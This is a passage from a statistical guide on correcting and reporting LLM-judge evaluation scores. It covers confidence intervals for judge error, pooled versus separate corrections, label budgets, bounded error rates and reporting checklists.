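The normal interval includes impossible negative rates and its upper end is too low, so it makes the judge look more accurate than the data justify. If the true error rate is 4%, about 13% of samples of 50 contain no errors, and each gives an interval from 0% to 0%. As a result, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time.

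The mean residual has the same problem. For matched pass/fail results, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval. It suits the mean residual of a pass/fail judge, which is the human pass rate minus the judge's pass rate on the same outputs. The method adds one wrong pass and one wrong fail to the data before applying the normal formula, like the two invented items in the section on tests. If the judge makes no errors on 50 outputs, the interval is −5 to +5 percentage points instead of 0 to 0. If it wrongly passes three of the 50 and wrongly fails none, the interval is −14 to +3 points instead of −13 to +1.

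Arawjo compared such intervals on real data in which a small model sorted support tickets under eight prompts. Each simulated evaluation used 20 of 120 tickets and compared all 28 pairs of prompts. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, 95% intervals from an ordinary bootstrap contained the true difference 88% of the time, and those from a refined version 82%. Even after a correction, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals missed its true difference in about 90% of evaluations, compared with 0.6% for Bonett–Price. However, the Bonett–Price intervals had low power with small samples. They ruled out the worst prompt only 3% of the time with 20 tickets, but 97% of the time with 80.

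Arawjo has not validated intervals for the difference between two groups with separately drawn items, so evaluators who use different prompts for each model should check a borderline result with a permutation test.

For the Rogan–Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues adjust the counts in a similar way, adding one success and one failure to the data for both sensitivity and specificity. Their interval also includes the uncertainty in both rates. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval shorter than 10 points, but the judge's pass rate there equals its false-positive rate, so the corrected pass rate is zero and the interval is cut off at zero. If the same judge passed 50% of outputs instead of 30%, their formula would give an interval about 21 points long with 100 good and 100 bad labeled outputs.

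## What to do after the tests

Once the tests are done, the evaluator has to decide how to correct the scores and what to claim. The choice depends mainly on the confidence interval for the difference in judge error. Suppose a difference of 5 points between two models would change the evaluator's decision:

| 95% interval for the difference | Result | Reasonable responses |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 22 points | The judge treats the models differently | Correct each model separately, or add the feature to the calibration function |
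| −3 to +4 points | Any difference is too small to matter | Use one correction and state the largest remaining error |
| −12 to +20 points | Unclear | Correct each model separately and accept wide intervals, collect more labels, or weaken the claim |

### Matching the response to the result

A separate correction for each group adds that group's mean residual to its average judge score. This assumes nothing about how the groups are related, but it is noisy: with pass/fail labels and the residual variance of 0.2 used earlier, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points with 50 labels per group and 6 with 200. The evaluator should correct every group this way, not just those with significant results, because significant estimates from small samples tend to be too large.

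For a continuous feature such as length, adding a term to the calibration function usually takes fewer labels than correcting each length band separately. The confidence interval then has to account for error in the fitted function. Landesberg and Narayan found that 95% intervals that ignored this error contained the reference value only 15% to 52% of the time. When they refitted the function in every bootstrap sample and added the mean residual on held-out items, coverage rose to 93% to 99%.

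If the interval rules out any difference that matters, the evaluator can keep one correction for all models and state how large the remaining difference between them could be. Suppose model A leads B by 10 points according to the judge, and the interval for A's mean residual minus B's is −3 to +4. The true lead is then between 7 and 14 points, apart from sampling error in the judge's scores. An interval this narrow takes about 1,250 pass/fail labels per model, so few evaluators will have one.

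After an unclear result, collecting more labels is often the best response, but testing again after each batch raises the chance of a false alarm. If the evaluator tests at the 5% level, doubles the sample and tests all the labels again, that chance is about 8%. Using a p-value threshold of 0.029 for each test brings it back to 5%.

If the judge can hardly tell good outputs from bad ones, the evaluator may as well use the human labels alone. PPI++ comes close to doing this automatically when each model has its own labels. Fiedler gives the approximate weight on the judge's scores as

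λ = J × true pass rate × (1 − true pass rate) / (judge pass rate × (1 − judge pass rate))

If a judge has 60% sensitivity and 50% specificity and the model's true pass rate is 70%, λ is only 0.09, and the judge's scores reduce the variance of the estimate by less than 1%.

Sometimes the evaluator has to weaken or withdraw the claim. Fiedler warns against trying several corrections for a poor judge and reporting the one with the most favorable result. A correction can also make a comparison less accurate. In one of Fiedler's simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and the true gap between the models was 5 points. When J for the other model reached 0.6, correcting both models with shared error rates gave a result further from the truth than the raw judge scores.

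### Can a ranking survive a failed audit?

Landesberg and Narayan propose a fixed rule for the mean residual test. If a model passes, the evaluator reuses the existing calibration function. If it fails, the evaluator recalibrates with labels from that model, relies on those labels alone, or declines to publish an absolute score. The model's rank may still be valid, and on that basis they left their deliberately unhelpful system in last place.

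Using the ranking without correcting the error is safe only if the error cannot change the order. If the last-placed model's score is too high and the other models' scores are accurate, correcting the error lowers that model's score but leaves it last. Correcting an inflated score for a higher-placed model can drop it below others, so the evaluator has to compare the size of the error with the gap in calibrated scores.

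Even if two models pass the audit, their ranking may be wrong. Suppose model A has a calibrated score of 0.70 and model B has 0.64, with mean residuals of −0.05 and +0.05 and a standard error of 0.03 for each. Both models pass, since each residual is only 1.7 standard errors from zero. But the residuals differ by 0.10 (p = 0.02), and after correction B leads by 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to +0.12, so the evaluator can no longer tell which model is better.

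Absolute scores and rankings therefore need different tests. An absolute score requires the model's mean residual to be close to zero, while a ranking requires the models' mean residuals to be close to each other. Auditing before ranking is safer, because an error that differs between models can reverse the ranking. Landesberg and Narayan give this warning and recommend an audit when models are close, although they also say that evaluators who only want a ranking can postpone it.

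Withholding an absolute score can also be stricter than necessary. An evaluator can use the labels that revealed the error to correct it, by adding the model's mean residual to its calibrated score. Landesberg and Narayan mention this correction but advise against it as a default because it fixes only the average. It suffices for an evaluator who publishes only averages, provided the interval is narrow enough to be useful.

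### Why a weak test should not choose the correction

The approach statisticians call "test, then pool" works badly with small samples. It uses one pooled correction unless a test shows that the models differ.

Take four models with 50 labels each and a residual variance of 0.2. A separate correction has a standard error of √(0.2 / 50) = 0.063, and a pooled one has √(0.2 / 200) = 0.032. The pooled correction is less noisy, but it is biased for any model whose mean residual differs from the average of the four. The expected squared errors are

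pooled: deviation² + 0.001

separate: 0.004

Pooling is therefore better only if the model's own mean residual is within 5.5 points (√0.003 ≈ 0.055) of the average. The estimated deviation also has a standard error of 5.5 points, so a test detects a deviation of that size only about 17% of the time. If the four deviations together are just large enough for separate corrections to do as well as pooling, an omnibus test detects them only about 27% of the time.

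More labels do not solve this problem. With 200 labels per model, the break-even deviation and the standard error both fall to 2.7 points, so the test still detects a deviation of that size 17% of the time.

The next table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in one model's correction, in percentage points. The last column is for an estimate halfway between the model's own mean residual and the pooled mean residual. Partial pooling would give this estimate if the models' true mean residuals typically differed from their average by about 6 points.

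| True deviation | Chance that the test finds it | Pooled | Separate | Test, then choose | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.2 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 15% | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 45% | 10.5 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| 15 | 78% | 15.3 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 95% | 20.2 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 10.8 |

Testing first is never the best choice in this table, and when the true deviation is 5 points or more, it is worse than always correcting separately. Testing first also makes the intervals misleading. If the true deviation is 10 points, the test misses it more than half the time, and the evaluator then reports the pooled estimate with a margin of 6 points. That interval contains the model's true mean residual only 11% of the time.

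The same problem affects comparisons between two models. A pooled correction shifts both models' scores equally, so the gap between them is still the raw gap in the judge's scores. The raw gap has a smaller expected error than the gap between separately corrected scores if the judge's error differs by less than about 9 points between the two models. But the raw gap's interval covers only sampling error in the judge's scores, which may be 2 or 3 points, and not the judge's own error.

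Separate corrections for each model, or partial pooling, are the better default. A nonsignificant result from 50 labels per model is not enough to justify a single correction. A single correction is reasonable when there is evidence from outside the sample that the judge's error hardly varies between models, such as a large earlier audit of the same judge on similar models.

### How many labels a richer correction needs

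Correcting for several features at once quickly uses up the labels. With four models, two length bands and five categories of harm, there are 40 combinations, and 200 labels provide five for each. Adding up one effect per model, length band and category takes only nine numbers. At a residual variance of 0.2, the typical sampling error of the correction is:

| Correction | Numbers to estimate | Typical sampling error |
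|---|---|---|
| One for all outputs | 1 | 3 points |
| Sum of separate effects | 9 | 9 points |
| One for each combination | 40 | 20 points |

Correcting each combination separately is worthwhile only if the true values typically differ from the sum of effects by about 18 points or more.

*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) studies this trade-off for panels of up to seven judges by comparing two ways of predicting a human label from the panel's verdicts. A full table makes a separate prediction for every combination of verdicts, so seven pass/fail judges would need 128 predictions. Simpler functions, such as a weighted sum of the judges' scores, need roughly one number per judge.

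The simpler functions had a lower squared error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and label budget, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 11. The full table did well on artificial data in which the correct label depended on how six judges' verdicts combined. Its squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover the combinations of verdicts.

Zhu and colleagues recommend the full table only if it clearly improves predictions on held-out labels and its combinations contain enough labels. If it improves predictions but many combinations have almost no labels, they advise collecting more labels or pulling the table's estimates toward those of a simpler model. Their procedure uses separate sets of labels to order the judges, fit the functions and choose among them. Two hundred labels are hardly enough for that split, so an evaluator with a sample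 that small would do better to choose a simple correction before looking at the data.

These results concern predictions for individual outputs, but average scores for groups have the same underlying problem because each additional combination leaves fewer labels for the others.

### Placing limits on the judge's error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within limits. Their method

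1. uses the labeled sample to calculate a 75% credible interval for the judge's sensitivity and another for its false-positive rate,
2. finds the failure rate and the two error rates, within those intervals, that make the human labels and judge scores most probable, and
3. in a stratified version, divides the outputs into equal-sized groups by the judge's confidence, repeats the first two steps in each group, and averages the groups' failure rates.

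For example, if the judge flags eight of ten labeled failures, its estimated sensitivity must lie between about 60% and 88%. These limits narrow as labels are added. They keep the method from using implausible error rates to fit the much larger set of judge scores.

Shen and colleagues used the method to estimate a classifier's error rate on a dataset of toxic comments and the share of a model's responses that were unsafe on SafeRLHF. Without strata, it reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% on both datasets compared with other methods that did not use strata. The stratified version reduced it by up to 23% on the comments and by more than 30% on SafeRLHF when labels were scarce. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 43% more.

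The limits can introduce bias. A 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time, so in roughly 44% of samples at least one of the two intervals excludes the true error rate. Shen and colleagues also use the same labels to set the limits and to fit the model, which their theory does not cover. Their experiments use levels of judge confidence as strata, so they do not show how well the method would work with strata for length or harm category.

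In the extreme case, the evaluator fixes the judge's error rates at assumed values, such as rates borrowed from another model. This removes the noise of estimating the rates, but any mistake in them causes a bias that more labels do not remove. When failures are rare, a mistake in the false-positive rate causes the most bias. At a failure rate of 5%, it causes 19 times as much as an equally large mistake in sensitivity.

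Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are failures, and the judge has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. With 100 human labels and 1,000 outputs that have only judge scores, their formulas imply that assuming a fixed false-positive rate works better than estimating it only if the assumed rate is within about 2 percentage points of the true one, even if the assumed sensitivity is exactly right. The labeled sample would contain about 90 successes, so the evaluator could estimate the false-positive rate only with a standard error of 3 points. As with pooling, that is too imprecise to check whether the assumption is safe.

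### What to report

Readers need to know how the evaluator chose the labels and what the sample could have detected. For the four models tested earlier, a report could contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Sampling design | 50 outputs drawn at random from each of four models, with different prompts for each model |
| Human labels | One pass/fail rating per output; raters did not see the model's name or the judge's verdict |
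| Mean residuals with 95% intervals | A: +2 points (−10 to +14); B: −4 (−16 to +8); C: −2 (−14 to +10); D: −16 (−28 to −4) |
| Smallest detectable difference at 80% power | 25 points between two models chosen in advance; 31 if comparing all six pairs |
| Tests planned in advance | One test per model with a Bonferroni correction (significant only for D, p = 0.011); one omnibus test (p = 0.21) |
| Correction | Each model's own mean residual, whatever the test results |
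| Conclusion | The judge overrated D; the data do not show whether it overrated D more than the other models |

If the evaluator oversampled some outputs, the report should give their inclusion probabilities. It should also list separately any tests the evaluator thought of after seeing the data.

Fiedler recommends stating whether the models share a correction, giving the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, and saying which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. For example, an interval may cover the choice of labeled items but not variation between repeated runs of the judge. Landesberg and Narayan add a record of which items were excluded and why. They dropped 39 of their 5,000 prompts because model probabilities were missing or unreliable. That is less than 1%, but a similar number of exclusions could matter in a small labeled sample, especially if most came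 from one model or category.
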